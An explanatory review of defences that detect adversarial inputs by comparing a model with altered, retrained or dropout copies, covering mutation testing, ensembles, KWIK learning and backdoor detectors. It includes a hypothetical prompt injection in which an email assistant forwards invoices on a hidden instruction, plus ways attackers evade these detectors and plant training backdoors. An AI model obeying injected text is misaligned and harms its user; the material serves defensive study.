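# Detecting adversarial inputs by comparing a model with near-equivalent models: how the defences work and where they fail

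## The idea of checking a model against its neighbours

A comparison defence protects a machine-learning system against manipulated inputs by comparing the system's answer with those of other models that could have done the same job, or with the answer the same system reaches in another way. It then accepts, rejects or changes the original answer depending on whether the answers agree. Researchers have no single name for this approach, and papers on it appear under mutation testing, ensembles, randomisation, model multiplicity, consensus and counterfactual re-execution.

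Suppose someone adds a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a school bus. The picture looks the same to a person, but an image classifier now labels it "crocodile". The developer has a second version of the network, which she trained on the same pictures from a different random start, and it still labels the picture "school bus". The two networks agree on nearly every ordinary picture of a bus, so she can see from their disagreement that something is wrong, even without knowing the right label.

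Another example is an assistant built on a language model that can read a person's email and send messages. The user asks for a summary of the inbox, but one email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. The assistant writes the summary and forwards the invoices. When the developer runs the same request with that email hidden, the assistant only writes a summary, so the forwarding depended on the email and not on what the user wanted. A prompt injection is text like this, which a language model reads as part of its material and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists unauthorised emails and the theft of private data among the usual aims of such attacks.

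### Attackers, budgets and neighbours

The altered photograph and the email with the hidden order are both adversarial inputs, which are inputs built to make a model give a wrong answer or one the attacker wants. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of detectors, uses the standard formal definition for images. Given a model f and an ordinary input x, the attacker looks for an input x′ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x), while the distance between x′ and x stays below a set maximum. Without that maximum, the attacker could simply swap in a photograph of a real crocodile.

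That maximum is one kind of attack budget, meaning whatever the attacker may change or spend. A common budget for photographs lets each colour value, which ranges from 0 to 255, change by at most 8. This kind of closeness means little for text, so budgets there tend to limit attempts or computing time. Nasr and colleagues mention a well-known automated attack on language models that makes 512 queries to the model at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

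A fixed attack is designed without regard to the defence under test. Examples are reusing strings that once worked against other models and running a general-purpose search without adapting it to the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the input to defeat it. Nasr and colleagues follow the computer security convention of assuming that the attacker knows the system's design and has a great deal of computing power. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day of computation on a cluster of ordinary processors has not been shown to provide real security.

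Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish what an attacker knows about the model from what the attacker knows about the detector that guards it. An attacker may know every weight of a network (the numbers learned in training) without knowing that a detector is checking its outputs. The attack is then very strong against the undefended network but not adaptive, because it does not take the detector into account.

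A neighbouring model is one that could have stood in the deployed model's place and performs about as well on ordinary inputs. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study a precise relative of this notion. The Rashomon set contains every model f, within some family of models, for which

obj(f) ≤ obj(f̂) + ε.

Here f̂ is the best model in the family, obj is the error on the training data plus (usually) a penalty for complexity, and ε is a small tolerance, typically a loss of 1–3% in accuracy. The condition concerns only performance, so two members of the set may rely on quite different features of the input, or they may be effectively the same model. Anyone designing a comparison defence needs to know which is the case.

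### Where the neighbours come from

The easiest way to get a neighbour is to alter the deployed network slightly, for instance by adding small random numbers to its weights. A developer can make hundreds of copies this way in minutes and keep those whose accuracy has hardly dropped. Each copy is nearly identical to the original, so one would expect it to share most of the original's weaknesses.

Retraining takes more compute. The developer trains the model again with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights or the order of the data, and she may also change the architecture or the data itself. Many of these models already exist. Hsu and colleagues point out that ordinary development produces near-equivalent models when developers change the seed, try different training settings or restrict which features a model may use.

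A developer can also make this comparison without a second model. Many networks process an input in a series of layers, so the developer can attach a small classifier to an early layer and compare its answer with the final one, or switch off some of the units and see whether the answer changes. The developer can also leave the network unchanged and run it again with part of the input hidden, as in the email example, or with a patch of the photograph covered. Each of these is a route, meaning another way for the same system to reach an answer. A route shares weights with the deployed model, often all of them, so any independence it has must come from the difference in path or input.

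### What has to be true for the comparison to work

The method assumes that ordinary inputs get stable answers across near-equivalent models, and that an attack exploits peculiarities of one model, so its effect weakens when the model changes.

If both hold, a developer can detect adversarial inputs by measuring the label change rate, which is the share of neighbouring models that label an input differently from the deployed model. Suppose the developer has 200 altered copies of the deployed model. On a typical photograph, 3 copies give a different label, a rate of 1.5%, while on an adversarial photograph just across the deployed model's decision boundary, 60 do, a rate of 30%. Any threshold between the two rates separates the two photographs.

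The stability assumption holds only partly. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reported on pairs of image classifiers trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. On several standard image datasets, the two classifiers disagreed on about as many images as each one misclassified. If each classifier misclassifies 5% of ordinary images, a detector that raises an alarm at every disagreement would therefore flag about 5% of ordinary images. If 100 inputs in 100,000 are adversarial and the detector catches every one, it also raises about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in fifty is an attack. Using more neighbours and a higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets through attacks that disturb only a few neighbours.

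False alarms have a different cause when the second run hides part of the input. For example, a user may have told the assistant to handle requests for invoices, and an accountant may email to ask for them. If the second run hides that email, the assistant should behave differently. A change in behaviour shows that the hidden part mattered, which is suspicious only if that part should not have affected the action.

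When the other assumption fails, the deployed model and all its neighbours give the attacker's answer. The defence raises no alarm in this joint failure, and the developer may end up more confident than if she had not compared the models.

An adversarial input is said to transfer when it was built against one model but also fools another. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats transfer as evidence against the view that such inputs exploit a bug in one model, since programs written by different people would hardly contain the same bug. It favours the explanation from Andrew Ilyas and his co-authors that images contain fine patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the label, so different networks learn to use them. An attacker who edits those patterns is exploiting a property of the data, so any network trained on that data may be vulnerable.

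Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon note in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that inputs built to produce a chosen label carry over between architectures less often than inputs built to produce any wrong label. The school bus example comes from an early experiment with such targeted inputs. According to the Future of Life Institute, when the original model took an image for a crocodile, another model had at most a 4% chance of also labelling it a crocodile. This is encouraging for a detector, which needs only the two models to disagree, even if the second is also wrong. But the same experiment also introduced a method of building attacks against several models together, and attacks built this way did carry the chosen label over to other models.

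Hsu and colleagues put the dependence on disagreement into a short inequality. Let S′ be a set of inputs that someone has altered to fool the model f̂. Write L(f) for the share of S′ on which a neighbour f is wrong, and H for the share on which f and f̂ give different labels. Whenever f is wrong, either it disagrees with f̂ or f̂ is wrong too, so L(f) ≤ H + L(f̂). The same argument works with the two models exchanged, and together they give

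|L(f) − L(f̂)| ≤ H.

If the attack fools f̂ on 90% of the inputs and the neighbour disagrees on 10% of them, the neighbour is wrong on at least 80%. If a detector uses one neighbour and raises an alarm at any disagreement, H is also the share of altered inputs it flags. A good neighbour must therefore meet the competing requirements of agreeing with the deployed model on ordinary inputs and disagreeing with it on attacked ones.

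For linear classifiers they can say which kind of difference helps. Such a model multiplies the features of an input by a list of weights w and takes the sign of the sum as its label (+1 or −1). Its margin on an input is that sum times the correct label, so a negative margin means a mistake. The most damaging change of length η against a model with weights ŵ moves the input straight against ŵ, and the margin of a neighbour with weights w then falls by

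η‖w‖ cos(w, ŵ),

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and the cosine is that of the angle between the two lists of weights. At 60 degrees the neighbour loses half of what it would lose if it pointed in the same direction, and at 90 degrees it loses nothing. A neighbour whose boundary is merely shifted sideways, parallel to the original, loses the full amount. Plenty of such neighbours would give a developer a large collection of models and very little protection.

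By the same formula, an adaptive attacker can target two linear models of equal length at 60 degrees to each other by moving the input in the direction halfway between them. This has cos 30°, or about 87%, of the effect on each model that an attack of the same size aimed only at that model would have. A perturbation about 15% larger therefore has the full effect on both. Real networks aren't linear, and Hsu and colleagues argue that attacking many diverse models at once is demanding and that an input which fools them all may not exist. They also say that no single measure of diversity guarantees safety against every adaptive attack.

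### The same thought without a second model

The labelled examples in a training set are only a sample of what people mean by a category, so several interpretations of the category may fit them equally well.

In *If I were a well-intentioned AI*, a series of forum posts, Stuart Armstrong (2020) deliberately set aside his own frequent warnings against treating AI systems as people and asked what he would do if he were an image classifier that wanted to get things right. He would treat the labelled pictures as examples of the intended category, not as its definition. His example is a network that was supposed to recognise dumbbells but had learned to recognise a mixture of dumbbells and the arms that hold them. A classifier that treated its labels as examples could split the category into "metal with knobs" and "flexed arms", and detect when a picture scores high on one and low on the other.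 It could then flag the picture, answer "don't know", or ask its programmers which of the two they had meant.

Armstrong's proposals for adversarial inputs are more tentative. The classifier could attack itself, collect the inputs that fool it, and check whether a new image shares features with them. It could also look for a suspiciously high score for a label or an unusual pattern of active neurons. Because the attacker may know all the classifier's internal mechanisms, including the detector, Armstrong suggests randomising key parts of the detector or being extremely conservative. The classifier should also ask humans when possible. He doesn't propose comparing the classifier with retrained copies of itself, but his post and comparison defences are both motivated by the suspicion that one interpretation of the training data is not enough.

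Armstrong also admits a limit that applies equally to comparison defences. In the standard example of an adversarial input, a little noise makes a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon. The classifier lacks the human categories. It can at best detect an odd pattern of small changes, and it can't rule out that humans see those changes and mean the picture to count as a gibbon. More information about which images people regard as basically identical would help, but it has to come from people. A retrained copy has the same limit because it learned from the same labels. If the two networks disagree, either the labels left the matter open or one network has gone wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which answer people want.

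The idea of looking for such open cases is older than Armstrong's posts. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) use the term "inductive ambiguity identification" for training a system to detect and report cases that its training data don't settle. They retell a parable about a network that the US army supposedly built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did very well, but then someone noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" both fit the data, but they give different answers for a bright picture of an American tank, so the system should stop and ask when it sees one.

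The agenda describes a framework called KWIK learning ("knows what it knows") that does this. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), Jessica Taylor explained it with eight points on a plane, four positive and four negative, and four different boundaries that separate them correctly. When a new point falls on the positive side of some boundaries and the negative side of others, the learner asks a human for the label and drops the boundaries that got it wrong. Formally, on each input the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or declare the input ambiguous and see its label. It fails if it ever gives an answer that is further off. In the simplest case, with noiseless labels and a finite list of hypotheses, every question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with ten asks at most nine questions.

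This is the ideal form of a comparison defence, but it requires strict conditions. Taylor and colleagues say that efficient methods exist only for simple cases, such as small finite sets of hypotheses or linear models with few dimensions. The guarantee also requires that one of the hypotheses be correct. Otherwise they may all agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will give it without asking. Retrained networks are especially prone to this failure because they are only a few of the possible hypotheses and were all produced by the same training method. If training favours simple boundaries such as brightness, as Taylor and colleagues expect, ten retrained tank classifiers may well all have learned to classify by brightness, in which case they will all give the same answer for the bright American tank.

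The problem is harder still when an opponent can change the inputs. The agenda gives the hypothetical example of the Soviets disguising their tanks once they learn of the classifier, much as spammers already rewrite their messages to get past filters. Many guarantees for learners that make queries then fail, because they assume that new inputs resemble old ones. KWIK learning doesn't rely on that assumption, but it still requires the set of hypotheses to include the correct one.

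One remedy is to compare systems that are unlike each other. The computer scientist Wei Dai raised it in 2018, in a forum discussion about whether human values have weaknesses similar to those of image classifiers. He suggested that people have some protection because quick intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, and we feel confused when they conflict. He thought this protection was imperfect, because both can err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He wondered whether anyone had tried using cross-checks between unlike systems to defend against adversarial inputs in machine learning.

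Another researcher replied with a qualified no, saying that adversarial inputs tend to transfer between different architectures of deep network, so ensembles mostly don't help. The researcher said they had picked this up in conversation, gave no citations, and was discussing only variety among deep networks. They added that methods closer to nearest-neighbour classification, which labels an input by the most similar training examples, seemed more robust, but they didn't know whether anyone had combined these methods with deep networks.

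## Developers' experiments with slightly altered copies of one network

Slightly altered copies of the deployed network are the easiest near-equivalent models to make, but also the most likely to share its weaknesses. Yet in experiments by the method's developers, such copies disagreed with the original much more often on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018) reports the main experiments, which used two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). All the attacks were fixed, so the experiments did not test the method against an attacker who knows about it.

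### Making the copies

The method comes from software testing. In mutation testing, a programmer plants small faults in a program, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and runs the program's tests on each faulty version. If the tests still pass, they can't detect that fault. *TensorMutation* (2026), a paper on mutation testing, traces its use on neural networks to two tools from 2018, MuNN and DeepMutation. Wang and colleagues borrowed DeepMutation's ways of damaging a network but used the damaged networks to evaluate inputs instead of tests.

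A neural network consists of units called neurons, each of which adds up the outputs of earlier neurons after multiplying them by its weights. Wang and colleagues altered trained networks in four ways:

- Gaussian fuzzing picks weights at random and replaces each with a random number, drawn from a bell curve that has the mean and spread of the weights in that layer.
- Weight shuffling picks neurons at random and puts the weights of each one in a new order.
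- Neuron switching exchanges the weights of neurons in the same layer.
- Neuron activation inversion multiplies all the weights of a neuron by −1, which reverses what the neuron responds to.

The mutation rate is the share of neurons that the developer alters, or the share of weights for fuzzing. The MNIST network had 236 neurons, so a rate of 0.05 meant altering 12 of them. The CIFAR-10 network had 7,914, so a rate of 0.007 meant altering 56.

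Some copies are too damaged to be useful, so Wang and colleagues kept only those with at least 90% of the original's accuracy on the test pictures. The original CIFAR-10 network was right on 90.5% of test pictures, so an accepted copy could be right on as few as 81.5% and make almost twice as many mistakes. The method therefore produces some disagreement even on ordinary pictures. This rule is looser than the one for the Rashomon sets described earlier, which typically allow a loss of only 1–3%.

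Each accepted copy took 1.4 to 16 seconds to make, depending on the network and the kind of alteration. Running a picture through a copy took less than a millisecond. Wang and colleagues report that a developer who makes the copies in advance can judge whether a picture is adversarial within a tenth of a second.

Later research has found better ways to make altered copies, mostly for software testing. *MuFF* (2025) introduced two alterations that give finer control over weights and neurons, and it made copies 61 times faster than DeepCrime, a tool that imitates real mistakes people make when building such systems. It judged the copies by how well they expose weak tests, and whether they would also be better at exposing attacks is an open question. For language models, *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) looks for attacks by adding noise to the numbers that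 represent the words of a prompt, without changing the weights.

### How often the copies changed their answer

For a set F of accepted copies, the label change rate of an input x is

ς(x) = |{fᵢ ∈ F : fᵢ(x) ≠ f(x)}| / |F|,

where f is the deployed network and the vertical bars count the members of a set.

Wang and colleagues made 500 copies for each mutation rate and tried them on 1,000 correctly classified pictures. They also used up to 1,000 adversarial pictures from each of five attacks:

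- The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, each in the direction that increases the network's error.
- The saliency map attack changes a few pixels by a large amount.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
- DeepFool heads for the nearest decision boundary.
- The transfer attack aims at a substitute network that the attacker has trained to imitate the target.

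The averages under neuron activation inversion were as follows.

| Pictures | MNIST, mutation rate 0.05 | CIFAR-10, mutation rate 0.007 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 3.88% | 7.28% |
| Misclassified without any attack | 32.53% | 39.76% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 54.54% | 36.19% |
| Saliency map attack | 59.07% | 56.02% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 27.73% | 41.22% |
| DeepFool | 50.30% | 54.41% |
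| Transfer attack | 53.97% | 27.57% |

Attacked pictures also changed label clearly more often than normal ones under the other three kinds of alteration. The ratio between the two rates was larger when the alterations were gentler. On CIFAR-10, a Carlini–Wagner picture changed label nearly six times as often as a normal one at a mutation rate of 0.007, and nine times as often at 0.003.

A large ratio between the label-change rates for attacked and normal photographs is no use if both rates are tiny. With neuron switching at a mutation rate of 0.005, an average of 0.02% of copies changed the label of a normal CIFAR-10 photograph, and 0.37% changed the label of one altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack. The ratio is 18, but a developer who ran 300 copies on an attacked photograph would expect to see about one label change.

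### Why attacked inputs are unstable

According to Wang and colleagues, most attacks are designed to change the input as little as possible, so they stop soon after the label changes. This leaves the attacked picture close to the decision boundary. Altering the weights moves the boundary slightly in a random direction, and a picture close to it often ends up on the other side.

A linear model, whose label is the sign of a weighted sum of the input's features x, makes this precise. Suppose the developer adds independent random noise with standard deviation s to each weight. The sum then changes by a random amount with standard deviation s‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. If m is the size of the original sum, the share of copies that change the label is

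Φ(−m / (s‖x‖)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If m is twice s‖x‖, 2.3% of copies change the label. If m is only a quarter of s‖x‖, 40% do. An attacker who wants the rate down at 5% has to push the input further past the boundary, until m is 1.64 times s‖x‖.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) studies a related quantity, the smallest change to a network's weights that would give a single input a different label. The label changes once the weight change is large enough to reduce the input's margin to zero. The paper derives exact formulas for this smallest change in simple networks.

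However, distance from the boundary can't be the whole explanation. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack produced the most stable pictures of the five attacks. It searches for the smallest change, so its pictures should have been among the least stable if only distance mattered. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step without searching for the boundary, had twice the label change rate of Carlini–Wagner.

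A second possible cause is distance from the training data. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) explains that different networks that all fit the training data can give almost arbitrary answers elsewhere. The fast gradient sign attack on MNIST changed each pixel by about a third of its range, and the resulting smudged digits look unlike anything in the training set. Altered copies may therefore disagree about these digits even when the digits are not near the original network's boundary. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the two causes separately.

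### How many copies a developer has to ask

Running all 500 copies on every input would be wasteful, since a few are often enough. Wang and colleagues instead ran the copies one at a time and used the sequential probability ratio test, a method from the 1940s, to stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough.

Suppose the developer considers a label change rate of 10% normal and one of 20% suspicious, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. The test keeps a running score that starts at zero. A label change is twice as likely at a rate of 20% as at 10%, so each one adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693. An agreement is slightly less likely at 20%, so each one subtracts ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.118. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and clears the input when it reaches −2.94. Starting from zero, five label changes in a row raise an alarm, and 25 agreements in a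 row clear the input.

With the average rates for CIFAR-10, a Carlini–Wagner photograph gains

0.4122 × 0.693 − 0.5878 × 0.118 ≈ 0.216

per copy, so the test flags it after about 14 copies. A normal photograph, with a rate of 7.28%, loses about 0.059 per copy, and the test clears it after about 50.

If the attacker moves the photograph further from the boundary, until its rate is 5%, its score falls by 0.077 per copy. The test then clears it after about 38 copies, sooner than the average normal photograph. With these settings, the score tends to rise only if the rate is above about 14.5%. An attacker who gets the rate below that has a good chance of passing, and adding more copies makes the wrong verdict more certain.

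The test's 5% error limits apply to the chance of misjudging whether an input's label change rate is high or low, not the chance of misjudging whether the input is an attack. Some normal photographs do have a high label change rate, perhaps because they are blurred or show an unusual animal. The test will correctly judge their rate to be high and so wrongly flag them as attacks.

### Detection rates and false alarms

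Wang and colleagues set their threshold just above the average label change rate of normal pictures. This catches many attacks, but it also flags every normal picture whose label changes noticeably more often than average. The detection rates below are averages over the groups of attacked pictures and the group of ordinary misclassified ones. The mutation rate was 0.05 for MNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR-10.

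| Alteration | MNIST: detected | MNIST: false alarms | CIFAR-10: detected | CIFAR-10: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activation inversion | 96.4% | 10.3% | 90.6% | 26.0% |
| Gaussian fuzzing | 94.9% | 9.2% | 85.5% | 20.7% |
| Weight shuffling | 91.4% | 7.1% | 74.8% | 18.4% |
| Neuron switching | 83.9% | 5.3% | 56.6% | 15.4% |

Inversion needed an average of 74.1 copies on MNIST and 86.1 on CIFAR-10 to reach its detection rate, and normal pictures generally needed more copies. The published "normal" and "suspicious" rates are much closer together than 10% and 20%. For inversion on CIFAR-10, they are about 5.4% and 6.6%. By the formula above, the test would then need about 230 copies to judge a picture normal, even if every copy agreed with the original.

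The 26% false-alarm rate matters more than the 90.6% detection rate, because attacks are usually rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 96% of attacks while flagging 5% of normal inputs. Out of a million inputs, it would catch 96 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 50,000 normal inputs, so only about 0.2% of its alarms would be real.

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. In the example, this factor is 96/5, or about 19. For inversion on CIFAR-10 it is 90.6/26, or about 3.5, and for the other three alterations it is between 3.7 and 4.1. On these photographs, changing the alteration therefore mostly traded missed attacks against false alarms. On MNIST, where the original network is more accurate, the factors were between about 9 and 16.

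If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 96% of attacks can flag only about one normal input in 10,000 if half its alarms are to be real. Developers now sometimes test detectors at low false-alarm rates. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes such tests for a detector that compares the layers of one network. More false alarms are tolerable where attacks are common, or where an alarm only triggers a quick second check.

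#### Honest mistakes

The false-alarm rates above cover only pictures that the original network classified correctly. Wang and colleagues define an adversarial input as any input the network misclassifies, so they count an alarm on an unaltered but misclassified picture as a success. In the first table, misclassified CIFAR-10 photographs had almost the same label change rate as Carlini–Wagner adversarial images (39.76% and 41.22%), so no threshold on this rate can separate the two.

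Flagging ordinary mistakes as well as attacks is useful when the main aim is to avoid wrong answers. A system that reads road signs, for example, should hand over to a person whenever it is likely to be wrong, whatever the reason. But the extra alarms are a serious problem for someone looking for attackers. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 9.5% of photographs, or 95,000 in a million. If the detector flags nine in ten of these, they add 85,500 alarms to the roughly 235,000 on correctly classified photographs. With 100 attacks in the million, about one alarm in 3,500 would be an attack.

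An earlier version of the method shows the same overlap. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) randomly altered the picture instead of the network, which a developer can do without access to the weights. On CIFAR-10, this detector flagged about 88% of ordinary photographs that the network misclassified. It flagged a smaller share of the adversarial images from each of the four attacks tested, ranging from about 77% for the saliency map attack down to about 56% for Carlini–Wagner.

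### Dropout as a source of copies

Dropout, a technique used to train some networks, also offers a convenient way to produce altered copies. It switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the network doesn't come to rely on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends. If they leave it on, every run uses a different copy of the network, with some neurons missing. These copies tend to remain accurate because the network learned to work without some of its neurons.

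Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, ran each picture through 50 such copies, with half of the neurons in certain layers switched off. Each copy gives a list ŷᵢ of probabilities, one for each possible label. Their measure of uncertainty is the variance of these lists over the T = 50 runs:

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷᵢᵀŷᵢ − ((1/T) Σ ŷᵢ)ᵀ((1/T) Σ ŷᵢ).

The product ŷᵢᵀŷᵢ is the sum of the squared probabilities. If all 50 copies give "bus" a probability of 1, U is 0. If 25 give "bus" a probability of 1 and the other 25 give "crocodile" a probability of 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so U is 0.5. Unlike the label change rate, U can also rise when all the copies give the same answer but differ in confidence.

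They combined this measure with a second one that doesn't compare models. It estimates how densely the training pictures with the predicted label surround the new picture, based on activity in the network's last hidden layer. The combined detector's AUC (area under the curve) was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on a set of photographed house numbers. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. Some of the harmless pictures contained random noise, which made the task harder, but the developers also fitted the detector to examples of the same attacks they tested it on, making those attacks easier to detect.

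The paper's most useful result for judging comparison defences comes from testing uncertainty alone as a sign of attack. Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of one attack, the basic iterative method. The first stopped as soon as the network gave a wrong label, while the second continued for a fixed number of steps and moved the picture well past the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the first version raised uncertainty above that of the original picture in 83.4% of cases, but the second did so in only 4.0%.

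The second version needed larger changes than the first, but no larger than those of other attacks in the same experiment. Their average length was 2.14, compared with 2.70 for Carlini–Wagner. Nobody had designed this version to avoid detection. The combined detector still did well against it, scoring 95.4%, but this was due to the density measure, which fell in 98.8% of cases. The effect was weaker on MNIST, where uncertainty still rose in 60.7% of cases.

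This is strong evidence for the boundary explanation. It is also a reason for caution about both methods' detection rates, which depend heavily on attacks that stop early. Wang and colleagues didn't include an attack that deliberately continued past the boundary, so their averages leave out the kind of input on which Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty measure failed.

Wang and colleagues report that the label change rate beat the combined detector in five of six comparisons. On CIFAR-10 photographs altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, for example, inversion scored 92.6% and the combined detector 92.2%. But these figures can't show which detector is better. The scores they give for the combined detector are identical to those Feinman and colleagues had published, which came from different networks. The two groups also used different versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, one limiting the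 number of changed pixels and the other the overall size of the change.

Gal and Smith give a theoretical reason for expecting dropout to work. An ideal Bayesian network combines the predictions of every possible set of weights, counting each in proportion to how plausible the training data make it. These predictions differ on inputs unlike any in the data. Dropout samples from only a rough approximation of this collection, so it can give confident predictions where the ideal network would be uncertain. Gal and Smith searched for such "holes" to attack dropout networks. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) also describes inputs built to distort the uncertainty estimates themselves.

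The method also has a practical limit. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review of the field, pointed out that it works only on networks trained with dropout, and that a newer technique, batch normalisation, was giving better results in training.

Developers have continued to use the idea in specialised systems. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), one picture had an uncertainty of 0.222 before an attack, and 0.278, 0.434 and 0.555 under increasingly strong fast gradient sign attacks. But some clean pictures that the network classified correctly also had high uncertainty.

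*Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) applies dropout to data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. When an attacker adds false points to the data, a network trained only on unattacked data becomes noticeably less certain. Both papers used fixed attacks, so they extend the earlier finding to new kinds of data without testing its main weakness.

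### Backdoors reverse the signal

All the attacks described so far leave the network unchanged, but in a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with its training. For example, the attacker adds a small white square, called the trigger, to some of the training pictures and labels them all "1". The trained network classifies ordinary pictures correctly but classifies any picture with the square as "1".

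When a developer alters a network's weights, its output can be more stable for pictures with a trigger than for normal ones. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, tested networks for digits, traffic signs and faces and found that adversarial pictures were the most sensitive to changes in the weights and triggered pictures the least. They again explain this by distance from the decision boundary. A trigger has to work on every picture, so it usually carries them far past the boundary, whereas an adversarial change is made for one picture and can be as small as that picture allows.

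A detector that looks only for high label change rates will therefore treat a triggered picture as unusually safe. Jin and colleagues responded with a two-stage test. The developer first alters the network slightly and flags pictures whose labels change often. The developer then runs the remaining pictures through much more heavily altered copies, which change the labels of most normal pictures, and flags those whose labels stay the same. These copies have lost most of their accuracy on ordinary inputs, so they are no longer neighbouring models.

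With 100 copies for each stage, AUC scores ranged from 85% to 98% for Carlini–Wagner pictures and from 81% to 97% for triggered pictures. The 81% score was for a trigger spread across the whole face. Traffic signs scored 82%, which means that in 18% of random pairs of one normal and one triggered sign, the normal sign looked more suspicious. Some triggered pictures lay close enough to the boundary to change label along with the normal ones.

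The test was also slow compared with the network it protected. On digits it took 230 milliseconds, against 1.5 for the network's own answer.

Jin and colleagues also tried making the altered copies with dropout, which switches neurons off at random. It worked on the larger face and traffic-sign networks but could not separate triggered from normal digits on the small MNIST network. They think dropout often disabled the backdoor there because only a few neurons carried it.

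More recent detectors rely on stability from the start. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) alters the batch normalisation layers, which use learned numbers to rescale the values passing through a network. The developer makes copies of the network with these numbers multiplied by a factor such as 1.5, beginning with the last layers and working backwards, and records the copies' confidence in the original answer. In networks with a backdoor, confidence fell steadily for normal pictures but hardly changed for those containing the trigger. In a network without a backdoor, it fell at almost the same rate for both.

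Hou and colleagues support this with a theorem. Under certain assumptions about how a layer's values are distributed, increasing those values enough makes a network with a backdoor give every input the attacker's label. A normal picture's label therefore changes, while a triggered picture keeps the attacker's label. A normal picture that really belongs to the attacker's chosen class would seem to keep its label too, so if the backdoor turns every sign into a stop sign, the defence may flag real stop signs as attacks. Hou and colleagues report good results against 13 kinds of backdoor and against adaptive attacks they designed themselves.

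A developer can also use altered weights to check a network before deploying it. *CLIBE* (2024) does this for language models that classify text. It searches for a change to the weights that makes the model give a few reference texts a chosen wrong label, then applies the same change while the model classifies other texts. The change has little effect on these other texts unless the model has a backdoor. If it does, the change tends to activate the backdoor's neurons, and the model gives many of the other texts the wrong label too. The developer doesn't need an example of the trigger, whereas a detector that examines inputs has to wait until the attacker uses it.

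## Developers' experiments with separately trained models and with several paths through one network

Small changes to a network's weights move its decision boundary only a little, so an attack that pushes a picture well past the boundary can fool the altered copies too and escape detection. A separately trained network has a different boundary and may still classify the picture correctly. Developers have tried to exploit such differences using groups of separately trained networks or, with less computation, the layers of a single network.

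### Why retraining should help, and what it costs

An attack aimed at a linear model has only cos θ times as much effect on a neighbour at angle θ, by the formula given earlier. If a developer makes a copy by adding random noise a tenth as long as the weight vector, and there are many weights, the noise is almost perpendicular to the vector. It therefore turns the vector by about 5.7 degrees, and the attack keeps 99.5% of its effect on the copy. Deep networks have many different sets of weights that fit the training data about equally well, and training from a new random start can lead to a distant set. If the new weights behaved like a linear model at 60 degrees, the attack would have only half its original effect.

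That argument rests on an analogy. Wang and colleagues tested only altered copies, and the main experiments with retrained networks did not include altered copies, so neither measured the advantage directly. Retrained networks also share many errors because they usually learn from the same data.

Hsu and colleagues prove a bound that shows how much independence is worth. Suppose an attack fools each of k networks with a probability of at most p, which is below one half, and the developer takes a majority vote. Let ρ be the largest correlation between the failures of any two networks: 0 if one failure tells nothing about the other, and 1 if the two always fail together. The chance that the vote fails is then at most

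p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / (p(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ] + k(½ − p)²).

With 21 networks and p = 0.2, this ceiling is 7.8% when ρ is 0. If the networks' failures are fully independent, a tighter bound of 0.9% applies. When ρ is 0.5, the ceiling rises to 48%, and an unlimited number of networks would lower it only to 47%. So adding networks helps little if they tend to fail together.

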